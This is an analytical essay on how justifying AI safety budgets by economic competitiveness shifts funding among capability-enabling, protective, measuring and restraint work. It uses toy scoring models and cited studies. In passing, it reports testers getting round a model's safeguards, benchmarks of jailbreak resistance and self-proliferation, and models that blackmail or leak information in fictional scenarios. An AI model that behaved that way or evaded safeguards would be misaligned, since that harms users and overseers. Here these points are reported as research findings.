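# How framing safety investment as industrial policy changes what safety work gets funded

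## The argument that safety spending is good for the economy

Governments fund work to make technologies safer, including crash tests, training for people who defend computer networks and, since 2023, institutes that test artificial intelligence (AI) models. Officials often justify this spending on economic as well as safety grounds, saying it will bring jobs, skills, exports or a lead over rival countries. Supporters see the economic argument as a way to win larger and longer-lasting budgets. Critics suspect that it shifts money from safety work that would limit companies' products to work that helps sell them. Both could be right, since a budget can grow while the share spent on each kind of work changes.

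### Industrial policy and framing

Industrial policy is government action to strengthen chosen industries through subsidies, research money, training, procurement or standards. Economists often define it more widely. Juhász, Lane and Rodrik (2024), in *The New Economics of Industrial Policy*, include all policies that "explicitly target the transformation of the structure of economic activity" for some public goal, such as growth, good jobs or a cleaner energy supply. They treat choice as the defining feature of such a policy, because a government promotes one activity and not another, usually without saying what it has chosen not to promote. This matters for safety budgets because an agency can announce money for trustworthy AI without listing the safety work it has decided not to fund.

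Framing is the reason a government gives publicly for a programme, in its law, budget request, call for proposals or announcement. Unlike motive, it is a matter of record. An official who privately fears a catastrophe but publicly talks about exports has given the programme an economic framing. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US agency for measurement and technical standards, describes its mission in economic terms. Elham Tabassi, a senior NIST official, told Congress in October 2023 that the agency exists "to promote U.S. innovation and industrial competitiveness". Weeks later the Commerce Department put its new AI Safety Institute inside NIST, so the institute had a parent agency with an economic purpose from the start.

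### Four classes of safety work

"Safety" covers work with very different consequences for the companies concerned, and four classes help to keep them apart.

Capability-enabling safety work makes a product more useful or easier to sell, as well as safer. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, gives the example of a travel agency whose chatbot offers unqualified legal advice when a customer asks about cancelling a booking. Training the chatbot not to do this prevents harm and gives the agency a better chatbot.

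Protective work defends people or systems against harm without limiting the technology. *Accelerating R&D for Critical AI Assurance and Security Technologies* (Kraprayoon, 2025) lists protecting model weights, the files that make up a trained AI model, as one priority for federal research.

Measuring work consists of testing, evaluation and monitoring. It may inform limits but does not impose them. In November 2024 the US institute published its tests of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from the AI company Anthropic. Brookings' *A technical AI government agency plays a vital role* (2025) reports that the institute's researchers got round the model's safeguards with publicly available methods. Anthropic had agreed to the testing voluntarily, and the finding did not restrict the model's sale.

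Restraint means limits on building, selling or deploying a technology, and the research that makes those limits workable. For example, in *Advancing Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*, his written testimony to Congress, Jason Matheny, president of the research organisation RAND, proposed research on controls inside AI chips that would prevent anyone from developing large models without safety and security safeguards (Matheny, 2023).

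| Class of work | AI | Cybersecurity | Cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability-enabling | Training a chatbot out of giving bad legal advice | Encryption that lets a shop take card payments online | Better brakes |
| Protective | Guarding model weights against theft | Defending a hospital's network against intruders | Seat belts and airbags |
| Measuring | Testing a model's biological and cyber capabilities | Paying testers to try to break into a system | Crash tests |
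| Restraint | Chip controls that block models without safeguards | Export licences for spyware | A cap on a car's top speed |

The last row may confuse readers who know the car industry, where engineers call seat belts and airbags "restraints" because they hold the occupant in place. In the classification above they are protective work, because they leave the manufacturer free to build and sell the car.

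Whether safety work counts as measurement or restraint depends partly on what follows from it. A crash test is measurement, but it becomes part of a restraint when a law bans the sale of cars that fail it. Other classifications make restraint harder to see. In *Dewey Murdick's Testimony Before the House Science, Space, and Technology Committee*, Murdick, then head of a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, sorted the options for Congress into three groups: "run faster", which supports innovation; "tech protect", which limits misuse by authoritarian governments; and "consumer safety", which improves safety for users. A limit on what an American company may build doesn't clearly fit into any of them.

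The classes also differ in additionality, meaning the work that public money causes to happen and that firms would not have paid for anyway. Tsoy models a market in which one provider sells access to an AI model to several competing firms. The provider first decides how much safety training to do. It then bargains with each firm over a fee, the firms add safety training of their own, and finally they compete for customers. Accidents cost the firms money, so a firm's cost per unit of output is

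c = a + b / n^β

where n is the effective amount of safety-training data, b sets how much cost that data can remove, β sets how fast it does so, and a is the cost that would remain with a perfectly trained model. Profit alone buys some safety here. Competition generally pushes the firms to invest more than would maximise the profits of the industry as a whole. The provider may invest too little, because the bargaining leaves part of the gain with the firms.

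Tsoy's model excludes catastrophic risks and assumes that more safety training never makes an AI model less useful. It therefore describes only capability-enabling work, and gives no reason to expect a company to pay for research that might keep its own product off the market. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work* (2025) makes the standard economic argument that firms probably also supply too little exploratory research, because it has high upfront costs and its results spill over to rivals, and that public grants therefore remain essential. A public grant to improve the travel agency's chatbot would probably replace private money, but a grant for chip controls probably would not.

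### The size effect and the composition effect

An economic framing can change both the total amount of money for safety (the size effect) and how that money is split among the four classes of work (the composition effect).

Suppose that without an economic framing, a government would spend 10 million on AI safety and give 30% of it, or 3 million, to restraint. With the framing, the legislature grants 100 million, but only 5% of it, or 5 million, goes to restraint. Restraint gains 2 million even though its share of the budget falls to a sixth of what it was.

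Write B₀ for the budget without the framing and s₀ for restraint's share of it, and B₁ and s₁ for the same quantities with the framing. Restraint gains in absolute terms when

s₁B₁ > s₀B₀, which is the same as B₁/B₀ > s₀/s₁.

Funding for restraint rises only if the budget grows by a larger factor than restraint's share shrinks. In the example, the budget grows tenfold and the share shrinks sixfold, so funding rises. It would fall if the new share were below 3%. At 2%, restraint would receive 2 million, a million less than before.

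The net change also splits into two parts:

s₁B₁ − s₀B₀ = s₀(B₁ − B₀) + B₁(s₁ − s₀) = 27 million − 25 million = 2 million.

If the larger budget had been divided as before, restraint would have gained 27 million. The new division cut that gain by 25 million, to 2 million. An advocate can accurately cite the 27 million gain from the larger budget, and a critic the 25 million loss from the new division.

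B₀ is the budget that would have existed without the framing, which may differ from last year's budget. If an economic argument saves a programme of 10 million from a cut to 4 million, the size effect is 6 million, even though the budget has not grown. An absolute gain may also be too small to matter. In the example, funding for research on limits rises from 3 million to 5 million, while funding for the other three classes rises from 7 million to 95 million. If much of the work in those three classes helps companies deploy the technology sooner and more widely, the 5 million may achieve less than the 3 million would have before.

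### The advocates' case

In his testimony to the House Science Committee on 22 June 2023, Matheny wrote that the United States led the world in AI, but that a major accident at home "could dissolve our lead", much as nuclear accidents had set back the acceptance of nuclear power. He argued that government could instead make safety a "differentiator" for American industry, as it had been for early aviation, cars and pharmaceuticals. In those industries, he wrote, standards and testing had made products safer, which won consumers' trust and led to market leadership. He added that many AI companies were asking for oversight partly because "It's good for business."

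The historical part of this argument is two sentences long, and the official record of the House Science Committee shows that Matheny left the car industry off the list when he read it aloud. The economic part is stronger. An accident at one company would damage the reputation of every other company in the country, and the company that caused it would bear only part of the loss. Each company therefore has reason to spend less on prevention than would be best for the industry as a whole. Economists call this an externality, and Juhász and colleagues put externalities first among the accepted reasons for industrial policy.

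Matheny's requests also went well beyond product quality. Besides the chip controls, he asked for risk assessments before developers trained their models and a requirement to report computing clusters of more than about 1,000 AI chips. He also wanted cloud companies with federal contracts to check customers' identities before those customers trained large models. A witness can therefore argue from national competitiveness and ask for restraint in the same testimony.

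Others have used similar premises to argue for narrower programmes. At the same hearing Rumman Chowdhury, a specialist in responsible AI at Harvard, said that "Brakes help you drive faster", since drivers feel comfortable at speed only if they can stop. The analogy is a good defence of safety work that enables capabilities, but it gives less support to someone who thinks that a particular AI system should not be deployed.

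In a memo that the Federation of American Scientists published in June 2025, Kraprayoon argues that low public trust in AI will slow the uptake of uses that could bring growth and strengthen national competitiveness. Only 32% of Americans trust AI, according to the memo. Kraprayoon proposes federal research on security and on assurance, which means checking and certifying that a system meets stated requirements. Without public funding, Kraprayoon argues, companies will fix chatbots that give bad customer service but will probably neglect costly basic research, defences against attacks by foreign states, and the dangers that arise when many AI agents interact. Kraprayoon suggests moving 5–10% of existing federal AI research funds to this work and creating a fellowship and grant programme of about $40 million a year.

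That would increase the total amount of safety funding. But the memo's three priorities are the science of evaluation, the security of hardware and infrastructure, and the measurement and security of AI agents. All three involve measurement or protection, and none limits what a company may build or deploy. The proposed research consortium would reinforce this emphasis. Companies would contribute access to their models and computing credits, and in return would receive "Government-funded researchers working on their deployment challenges" and full commercial rights to the results. Researchers with that assignment are unlikely to study whether a product should be deployed at all.

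The Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, used the argument to defend the US institute. By March 2025 the new Trump administration had ordered a review of its predecessor's AI policies, and the institute had no permanent basis in law. Brookings urged Congress to give it one, arguing that rushing untested models to market would "scare away individual and institutional customers". It proposed voluntary testing of AI models, citing NIST's work on facial recognition as a precedent. Since 2017 NIST has tested and ranked software that developers submit voluntarily, so that buyers can compare brands. While defending the institute on economic grounds, the commentary also dismissed a risk the institute might have studied, that AI might escape human control, as "speculative and distracting".

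The approach has political appeal because an argument about manufacturing can reach officials who have little interest in AI safety. Representative Haley Stevens, a Michigan Democrat, praised NIST to the Trump administration's science adviser by linking it to her state's factories, according to the transcript in Tech Policy Press' *OSTP Director Kratsios Testifies on Trump AI Action Plan*.

### The critics' case

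Justifying public spending on safety by its benefits to an industry makes it harder to defend safety measures that cost that industry money. The AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of large technology companies, has documented this pattern in debates over regulation. Its March 2024 essay collection *AI Nationalism(s)* describes a narrative that treats support for the AI industry as innovation and regulation as "hampering national competitiveness". France, Germany and Italy, for instance, reportedly argued that strict duties for the makers of large general-purpose models under the European Union's AI Act would make Europe less competitive.

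AI Now Institute's *US-China AI Race* (2023) collects American cases. Mark Zuckerberg's notes for a 2018 congressional hearing, which a photographer captured, included the line "break up strengthens Chinese companies". In 2022 a vice president of the US Chamber of Commerce cited the race with China in opposing a federal privacy bill. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, made the same argument at a U.S. House hearing on AI regulation in May 2025. He supported a moratorium on state AI laws and quoted a committee chairman's warning that regulating like Europe or California "puts us in a position where we are not competitive". Amba Kak, co-director of AI Now, opposed the moratorium but also spoke of American leadership, calling for "a race to the top".

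This is good evidence that companies and their allies use competitiveness to argue against restraint. But the cases concern competition law, privacy law and AI regulation, and do not show that a research programme with an economic justification funds less work on limits. In a more relevant essay from the 2024 collection, Matt Davies warned that the UK's AI Safety Institute "risks essentially becoming the provider of voluntary services to large incumbent companies". Economists would call this political capture, one of the two main practical objections to industrial policy that Juhász and colleagues discuss. The institute was only months old when Davies wrote, so his warning was a prediction.

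Economic theory offers some support for the critics. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) reviews models of technological races, including one by Armstrong and colleagues in which the value of arriving first can weaken the incentive to be careful. A government that promises rewards for national leadership raises that value. The models do not establish how much it does so or whether this affects safety budgets.

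Other critics focus on names and labels. In *Renaming the US AI Safety Institute Is About Priorities, Not Semantics*, Carvão, Yashiro and Jeloka (2025) argued that dropping "safety" from the institute's name marked a change of purpose from reducing long-term risk to speed and competitiveness. They also analysed 10,068 public comments on the federal government's AI plan. Among large technology companies, 41% of submissions favoured faster development with fewer constraints, while close to 94% of civil society respondents concentrated on the public interest, responsible AI and safety. The comments show what each group wanted, but in July 2025, a month after the name change, nobody could know whether the institute's spending would follow its new name.

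Companies have also adopted the label. OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) presents proposals that the company calls "intentionally early and exploratory". Tech Policy Press' *OpenAI's New Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age is a Policymercial* compares them with SB 1047, a California bill that OpenAI had lobbied the governor to veto. The bill called for outside audits of the most advanced models and for incident reports, and OpenAI's paper similarly suggests "auditing regimes" and "incident reporting". The article leaves open the possibility that OpenAI may have objected mainly to a state making such rules. Even so, the paper offers for discussion measures that the bill would have made binding on the company.

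The most far-reaching criticism comes from Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), who argue in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* that AI companies now decide for themselves how much risk is acceptable and point to a race with China to justify weaker risk thresholds. They distinguish a risk threshold, the level of exposure above which somebody must act, from risk tolerance, the amount of risk a society will withstand. During the Cold War, the nuclear engineer Chauncey Starr proposed an upper limit for nuclear power of 100 deaths a year per million people, which he took to be about the level of risk people accept in everyday life. Although he proposed it in the middle of an arms race, he thought society should decide what risk was acceptable, with engineers supplying the numbers.

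Such a shift can greatly increase how often a system is allowed to fail. The paper reproduces a standard engineering scale on which a system at the strictest level may fail on 0.001–0.01% of the occasions when someone needs it. At the loosest level it may fail on 1–10% of them, a thousand times as often. A laxer threshold would also affect budgets, since meeting it would take less safety work and fewer systems would run into limits. This effect on budgets is an inference, as the paper deals mainly with military AI and contains no data on spending.

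### What evidence would favour each side

Advocates need to show that the economic argument brought in money that a safety argument alone would not have. The best evidence would come from a programme that requested funds under both framings. Without one, researchers could look at a year of cuts and check whether programmes with an economic justification kept their funding while similar ones lost it. Advocates would also need to show that the money paid for work companies were not already doing, and that restraint received at least as much funding as it would have otherwise.

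The critics would need to show that restraint's share of funding fell after a programme acquired an economic framing, and how the new wording caused the fall. The wording might, for example, have changed the eligibility rules in a call for proposals or the way reviewers score projects. The critics' case would be strong if the share fell so far that restraint received less money even though the budget grew. If restraint received almost nothing before the framing changed, the framing cannot be what took the money away, and there must be another cause.

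Kraus (2025), in *Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety*, notes that a 2025 G7 statement on AI never used the word "safety", two years after the group drew up a code of conduct full of risk measures. He attributes the wider shift to the Trump administration, competition with China, industry lobbying and AI's growing commercial success. His most useful case is France, which proposed rules for general-purpose models but turned against them about 18 months later, in late 2023, when it had a promising AI company of its own in Mistral. Trump's election cannot explain that reversal because it came a year later.

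Forces like these can change a government's language and its spending at the same time, so a drop in restraint funding after a change of wording is weak evidence on its own that the wording caused it. Juhász and colleagues describe the same problem in research on industrial policy generally. Governments choose which industries to support for reasons that outsiders cannot fully observe, so researchers cannot use simple correlations to tell a government that pursues development from one that serves private interests. The most informative comparison would be between two safety programmes in the same country and the same years, facing the same lobbyists, where only one acquired an economic framing.

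## How funding criteria steer which safety projects are done

An economic framing affects individual projects once a funder counts economic benefit when choosing between proposals. A simple rule of this kind gives each proposal

score = safety value + w × economic value

where w is the weight that the funder puts on economic benefit. At w = 0 only safety counts, and at w = 1 a point of economic value is worth as much as a point of safety.

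### Ranking five projects

Suppose five teams apply for grants of equal size. The first wants to improve the reliability of coding agents, which are AI systems that write and run software with little supervision. The second would test AI systems for security flaws. The third proposes interpretability research, which would study how a model's internal workings produce its answers. The other two propose restraint research. One would develop ways to verify that companies keep to a limit on the size of training runs. The other would write shutdown criteria, specifying in advance which test results require a developer to switch a system off.

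The table gives each project invented values for safety and economic benefit. The restraint projects have negative economic values because the limits they make workable would reduce companies' sales.

| Project | Safety | Economic | Score at w = 0 | Score at w = 0.5 | Score at w = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reliable coding agents | 4 | 8 | 4 | 8 | 12 |
| Security testing | 6 | 5 | 6 | 8.5 | 11 |
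| Interpretability | 6 | 3 | 6 | 7.5 | 9 |
| Verifying limits on training runs | 8 | −2 | 8 | 7 | 6 |
| Shutdown criteria | 7 | −4 | 7 | 5 | 3 |

With money for two projects, the funder chooses verification and shutdown criteria at w = 0. At w = 0.5 it chooses security testing and coding agents, and restraint gets no funding. It chooses the same two projects at w = 1, where coding agents rank first after ranking last at w = 0. The combined safety value of the funded projects falls from 15 to 10.

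It takes only a modest weight to produce this result. A project with safety value s₁ and economic value e₁ overtakes a safer but less profitable one, with values s₂ and e₂, when

w > (s₂ − s₁) / (e₁ − e₂).

Security testing overtakes shutdown criteria once w, the weight on economic value relative to safety, exceeds 1/9, and verification drops out of the top two once w exceeds 0.4. A funder who considers economic value less than half as important as safety can therefore end up funding no work on restraint.

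Suppose the economic argument persuades the legislature to fund four projects instead of two. At w = 1, the verification project ranks fourth and is funded again, but the shutdown criteria project is still unfunded. Compared with two grants at w = 0, the combined safety value rises from 15 to 24, but only one restraint project is funded instead of two, because the budget doubled while restraint's share fell from all of it to a quarter. If the budget without the economic argument had covered only one project, the number of restraint projects would have stayed at one.

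Extra money helps verification here because a good safety value can make up for a poor economic one. But if the call for proposals requires every project to show an economic benefit, both restraint projects are ineligible, whatever the budget. If the funder instead uses economic value only to break ties on safety, such as the one here between security testing and interpretability, the restraint projects lose nothing. The exact wording of selection rules, such as those of the US National Science Foundation, therefore matters as much as whether there is an economic goal.

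Reviewers also have to decide what counts as economic value. A reviewer who accepts Matheny's argument that one serious accident could set back the whole American AI industry might give verification a positive economic value, while one who considers only next year's sales would not.

### Whether safety work has economic value

The example assumes that the projects with the highest safety values have the lowest economic values. If safety and economic value usually went together, changing w would hardly affect the ranking. The most relevant evidence concerns benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions or tasks for comparing AI models. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart et al., 2024) examined whether models that score well on safety benchmarks are simply the more capable ones. The title is the paper's term for presenting capability improvements as safety progress.

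They began with the scores of 26 chat models on twelve capability benchmarks, covering subjects such as mathematics, logic and medicine. After putting the benchmarks on a common scale, they used principal component analysis to find the weighted combination of scores on which the models differed most. That one combination accounted for about 71% of the variation between models. If B is the table of scaled scores and PC₁ the list of weights, then

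capabilities score of model i = (B · PC₁)ᵢ.

Ren and colleagues next ranked the models by capabilities score and by their score on each safety benchmark, then calculated the Spearman correlation between the capabilities ranking and each safety ranking. A value of 1 means the same order, −1 the reverse order, and 0 no relation. On every safety benchmark, a higher score meant a safer model. For comparison, correlations between capability benchmarks averaged about 0.68. The researchers treated any correlation below 0.40 as low.

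| What the benchmark tests | Benchmark | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| Moral knowledge | ETHICS | 0.82 |
| Avoiding common misconceptions | TruthfulQA | 0.81 |
| Giving answers that people prefer | MT-Bench | 0.79 |
| Avoiding group bias in decisions such as loans | Discrim-Eval | 0.33 |
| Resisting automated attempts to bypass safeguards | Tree of Attacks with Pruning | −0.43 |
| Not repeating the user's own opinion | Sycophancy | −0.67 |
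| Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | WMDP, biosecurity part | −0.88 |

Scores on around half of the safety benchmarks closely tracked capability. Since customers pay for capable models, work on the properties they measure probably has economic value, like the coding-agent project in the example. Other properties got worse as models became more capable. For biological weapons, this is largely due to how the benchmark works, because knowledge of biology raises a model's capabilities score and lowers its safety score.

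However, capability is an imperfect proxy for economic value. A bank may well pay for a chatbot that resists manipulation, even if more capable models are no better at resisting it. These benchmarks also don't cover restraint, because they score models, and a shutdown criterion is a rule for the people who run them. The negative economic values in the example are therefore based on reasoning about companies' interests, and the correlations neither confirm nor refute those values.

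The choice of metric can matter as much as the choice of topic. Ren and colleagues compared two measures of calibration, which is how well a model's stated confidence matches its accuracy. Across chat models, the correlation with accuracy was 0.96 for the Brier score but only 0.20 for root-mean-square calibration error. The Brier score tracks accuracy more closely because it combines calibration error with a second term that shrinks as a model becomes more accurate. A funder who judged calibration projects by comparing different models' Brier scores would mostly reward whoever had the most accurate model.

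A later study, *PropensityBench* (2025), complicates these findings. It scores how inclined models are to behave dangerously in areas such as cybersecurity and self-proliferation, and reports a correlation of only about 0.10 between models' safety and their rating on LMArena, a site where users vote for the better of two anonymous answers. This suggests that improving a product does not necessarily make it safer. However, Ren and colleagues had included an earlier version of the same leaderboard among common tests of alignment (how well a model follows people's intentions) and found a correlation of 0.62 with capability. Researchers have therefore used the same leaderboard to measure both safety and capability.

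Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, ran four safety benchmarks for AI agents on up to 22 models from 2024 and 2025. In one of them, R-Judge, a model reads records of agents' actions and labels each record safe or unsafe. Its headline score, F1, had a correlation of 0.76 with a general knowledge test. The correlation fell to 0.16 when they counted only how often a model recognised harmless records as harmless. F1 also had a more basic flaw. If a share π of the records are unsafe, a program that labels every record unsafe scores

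F1 = 2π / (1 + π).

Because 52.7% of the records are unsafe, a system that labeled every record unsafe would get an F1 score of 0.69, higher than five of the 21 models with valid results. A funder who paid by this score could reward a system that had learned nothing about safety.

Wang and colleagues also found that results changed as they added models. The correlation of 0.16 had been 0.85 among the first nine models. Among seven models, there appeared to be a trade-off between recognising harmless records and refusing harmful tasks (a correlation of −0.64), but it disappeared among 18 models. They describe all their analyses as exploratory. This instability is also a reason to be cautious about the 2024 figures, which came from 26 chat models.

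One of the study's tests comes closer to measuring commercial value. The researchers compared models' scores on three of the safety benchmarks with their success on 40 simulated retail tasks. Models with more general knowledge did better at the tasks (a correlation of 0.60), but once the researchers controlled for general knowledge, the safety scores did not help to predict success. However, with about 20 models, the test could reliably detect only correlations of roughly 0.62 or more. Safety work may still have some commercial value or cost that the study was too small to detect.

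The scoring rule also treats safety as one number. *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026) reuses the 2024 data to compare nine benchmarks that do not simply track capability. Most had very low correlations with one another, apart from three that test resistance to jailbreaks, prompts designed to get round a model's safeguards. Two reviewers could therefore give the same project very different safety values if they had different kinds of safety in mind.

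Economic value can even enter funding criteria through the definition of safety. According to *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026), researchers usually count a refusal to answer a harmful question as safe, but some recent work also considers whether the response is helpful, for instance because it explains the refusal. A model that explains its refusals is probably also a better product. A project to build one would benefit from the broader definition even at w = 0.

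### New research or new wording

Funding criteria may change what researchers work on, or only how they describe it. Ren and colleagues name grant applications as one of three sources of safetywashing, because researchers have an incentive to present capability work as safety work when a funder wants safety research. They give no data on applications, but studies of other sciences help show how researchers respond to funding incentives.

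In *The Elasticity of Science*, Myers (2020) used data from the National Institutes of Health, the main US funder of medical research, which sometimes invites applications on a topic it chooses. He concluded that it takes a lot of money to change a scientist's research direction even slightly. According to an earlier draft quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), moving a scientist by one standard deviation, "a qualitatively small difference", required four times the usual funds, or an extra $1 million a year.

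Scientists mostly applied for grants that matched their earlier work. The American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020), a summary of Myers's article, compares scientists by how similar a funding call was to their earlier work. Being in the top 1% for similarity affected the chance of applying roughly 100 times as much as being at the 80th percentile. Grant size had a much smaller effect than similarity.

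If AI researchers behave in the same way, an economic criterion would change which safety research gets done mainly by changing who gets the money. Specialists in shutdown criteria would lose their grants and would not usually start building coding agents. The change would also be hard to reverse, because a government that later wanted more restraint research would have to pay a lot to get it from people who had spent years on something else. AI researchers may find switching easier than medical researchers do, since a new topic seldom requires a new laboratory. However, Myers found that productive scientists pursued the targeted grants, which may have more than made up for the extra cost.

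Mancuso and Broström (2023), in *Research grant funding as a device for directing scientific attention*, studied 21 calls that the Swedish Foundation for Strategic Research issued on chosen topics between 2011 and 2018. They measured how closely the text of researchers' publications resembled the text of each call, and compared applicants with similar scientists who had not applied. In the five years after applying, applicants' work moved towards the call by 12.3% of a standard deviation more than non-applicants' work did.

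The rejected applicants moved almost as far, by 11.6% of a standard deviation, and Mancuso and Broström found no significant difference between them and the winners. They suggest that researchers gain new ideas and contacts from writing an application and use them even without the grant. If so, a call for commercially useful safety research could influence many more teams than it funds.

The finding could have other explanations. Scientists already planning to move towards a topic may be more likely to apply, and matching them with people who had similar publication records would not fully remove that difference. Because the study compares words, someone who adopted a call's vocabulary without changing their research would also seem to have moved towards it.

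Interviews can help distinguish changes in the content of research from changes in its wording. Grit Laudel interviewed experimental physicists at Australian and German universities. In *The art of getting funded*, she reports that physicists who depended on outside money developed strategies for choosing funders and adapting their research to them, and that these strategies differed between the two countries. A related paper, *The 'Quality Myth'*, uses interviews with 45 German and 21 Australian physicists to test whether a good proposal is enough to win a grant.

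Her later chapter, *Researchers' responses to their funding situation* (2023), distinguishes four responses: researchers may try to change the funding available to them, find new ways to get money, use what they have differently, or change the content of their research. Laudel argues that all four affect content. A team that wins a grant for reliable coding agents and quietly spends part of it on shutdown criteria can continue its own agenda, but with less time and money than a direct grant would have provided.

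Danish scientists describe a similar experience. *Maneuvering through a Changing Funding Terrain* compares two groups of biomedical researchers at the same public university, one in privately sponsored centres and the other in an ordinary department. As money became concentrated on fewer specialties, many of which interested private funders, the scientists felt considerable pressure to adapt their research. Such accounts show that researchers believe funding affects which problems they choose, but not how much research it changes. Gläser and Laudel reviewed the wider literature in *Governing Science* and concluded that little was known about how governance affects the content of research.

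Relabelling can also help restraint projects. Suppose the verification team persuades reviewers that its methods would also help companies protect their chips from theft, and the reviewers raise the project's economic value from −2 to 4. At w = 1 its score rises from 6 to 12, and it wins one of only two grants for the same work. Anyone who counted restraint projects by their titles would then miss it. To measure the composition effect, researchers need to look at what a project produced as well as what its application promised.

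### Bringing protection forward

Supporters of commercially valuable safety work can reasonably reply to critics that the order in which technologies arrive can matter more than whether somebody profits from them. This is the idea behind differential technological development, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed in the early 2000s. He recommended speeding up technologies that protect people relative to those that endanger them.

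For example, companies will eventually sell tools that find flaws in software, because such tools have obvious customers. But if a public grant gets these tools to hospitals before criminals have equally good tools for attack, it prevents harm in the meantime. The commercial value may even be an advantage, since hospitals are more likely to adopt a tool that a company maintains and improves.

The argument depends on how the grant changes both arrival dates. Suppose a danger would appear g months before the protection against it. If a grant brings the protection forward by p months, but also brings the danger forward by d months because the research makes AI more capable, then

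new gap = g − p + d.

A grant shortens the period of exposure only if it brings protection forward by more months than it brings the danger forward. Suppose protection would otherwise arrive 24 months after the danger. A grant that brings protection forward by 18 months and the danger by 3 reduces that gap to 9 months. If it brought the danger forward by 20 months instead, the gap would grow to 26 months.

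Ren and colleagues use a related term, "differential safety progress", for technical improvements that help a model's safety more than its other properties. Their results give reason to doubt that a grant would speed up protection more than danger. More capable models did better on tests of truthfulness, but they also knew more that could help someone build a weapon. But these correlations can't settle the question, because they compare finished models and don't measure how much sooner a grant would bring about either the protection or the danger.

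Making coding agents more reliable has an uncertain net effect on safety. It prevents accidents, but it also lets companies give agents longer and more consequential tasks. Work such as securing model weights probably has a stronger claim to safety funding, since it protects a model without making it more capable.

### Work that companies would pay for anyway

The additionality objection is that companies might have done the same work on the same schedule without the funding, which would make p zero in the equation above. An economic criterion makes this more likely because, as in Tsoy's model, companies have a reason to pay for projects that are valuable to them.

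The five projects show how much difference this can make. Suppose that, without grants, companies would do 90% of the work on coding agents, half of the security testing, 40% of the interpretability research, and none of the restraint research. The four projects that win at w = 1 have a combined safety value of 24, but the grants add only 15 of it:

0.4 + 3 + 3.6 + 8 = 15.

The two restraint projects funded at w = 0 also add 15, for half the money. On these assumptions, the economic argument doubled the budget without increasing safety. Under different assumptions, the larger budget would add more. For example, if companies would do only half of the coding-agent work, the four grants would add 16.6.

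Ren and colleagues make a technical version of the objection, arguing that ordinary progress will probably deliver any safety property that improves with general capability, and that safety researchers should work on problems that will remain as models grow. Wang and colleagues may have found one such problem. In fictional scenarios where a model could blackmail someone or leak information, models with more general knowledge tended to behave worse (correlation −0.44).

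Safety work that has a low correlation with capability might be done even without a grant. Companies already have reasons to resist jailbreaks, for example, because jailbreaks can embarrass them and drive away customers. Grants may also be useful for work with commercial value, since companies may neglect basic research and a hospital may need a security tool long before it can afford one. A sensible economic criterion would favour projects that have widespread benefits but that no single company could profit from funding.

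The Swedish study suggests that additionality can be a problem even where companies are not the alternative source of money. Winners did not publish significantly more papers than rejected applicants, and Mancuso and Broström think many of the rejected researchers found other funders. A safety funder could also track what happens to its own rejected applicants. If a rejected coding-agent team soon finds a company to pay for its project, while a rejected team working on shutdown criteria breaks up, the grant would have achieved more with the second team.

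## Competitiveness and training goals in the US national AI research institutes

The National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds much of the basic research at American universities, runs a network of National AI Research Institutes. Each institute is a group of universities and partners that receives about $20 million over five years to work on one theme, such as farming or weather forecasting. NSF and its partners have set up 29 institutes since 2020. NSF's *National Artificial Intelligence Research Institutes* (2023), a booklet introducing the network, is subtitled "Accelerating Research, Transforming Society, Growing the American Workforce".

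Trustworthy AI was one of the six themes in the institutes' first call for proposals, so safety research has competed for institute funding from the beginning. The institutes were never a safety programme, however, and their funding was publicly justified on the basis of jobs and national leadership.

### The law and the money

NSF published that first call in October 2019, more than a year before the National AI Initiative Act of 2020 became law, so the Act gave a legal basis to a programme that already existed. The U.S. Code's *National Artificial Intelligence Initiative* lists the Act's purposes, which include keeping American leadership in AI research, preparing the workforce for AI, and leading the world in developing and using trustworthy AI, which presents trustworthiness as something for the country to lead in.

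The U.S. Code's *National Artificial Intelligence Research Institutes* allows two kinds of institute. One kind works on an economic or social sector, such as health or manufacturing, and must include a component on the ethical, societal, safety and security implications of using AI there. The other works on a challenge that cuts across sectors, such as trustworthiness, but the law does not require any institute to be devoted to trustworthiness.

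The Act authorises the programme but does not fund it. NSF must run it "subject to the availability of funds", so its budget depends on what Congress appropriates each year. The National Science and Technology Council's *FY2025 National Artificial Intelligence Research Institutes* (2024), the annual report that the Act requires, puts federal spending on the institutes at $118.5 million in 2023 and $69 million in 2024, with $72.3 million projected for 2025. Its entries describe each institute's focus and partners but do not separate spending on safety from the rest, so readers can only estimate safety's share from what the institutes study.

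### What applicants had to promise

In its first call, *National Artificial Intelligence (AI) Research Institutes* (2019), NSF justified the trustworthy AI theme by calling trust in AI systems "a key element in accelerating their adoption for economic growth". The research it requested was broader than that reason suggests, covering formal guarantees of reliability, explanations that users can understand, protection of personal data and the prevention of harmful bias. NSF also told applicants to include the study of governance and ethics.

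Applicants in every theme also had to write a section on education and workforce development, and reviewers had to judge how well the institute would "grow the next generation of talent". The compulsory ethics plan was limited to one page and dealt mainly with staff training, research conduct and intellectual property. NSF's *National Artificial Intelligence (AI) Research Institutes* (2021), the call for proposals due in 2022, kept both requirements. Although the Act was in force by then, the call still did not require every proposal to include a section on safety. Some themes did cover safety, and applicants for the education institutes, for example, had to address algorithmic bias, transparency, security and privacy.

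A training requirement probably has little effect on which research wins funding. A team that studies when to switch off an AI system can train doctoral students just as well as a team that builds farm robots. The requirement moves some money from research to training, but it does so for every applicant.

Economic benefit is different, because some topics promise more of it than others. NSF requires every proposal to satisfy two criteria: intellectual merit, the potential to advance knowledge, and broader impacts, the potential to benefit society. NSF's examples of broader impacts include a "globally competitive STEM workforce" and "increased economic competitiveness of the United States". They also include public well-being and national security, and NSF states that the list is not complete. A proposal on limits for AI could therefore do well on broader impacts without any economic benefit.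 In terms of the scoring rule described earlier, economic value adds points but is not a condition of eligibility.

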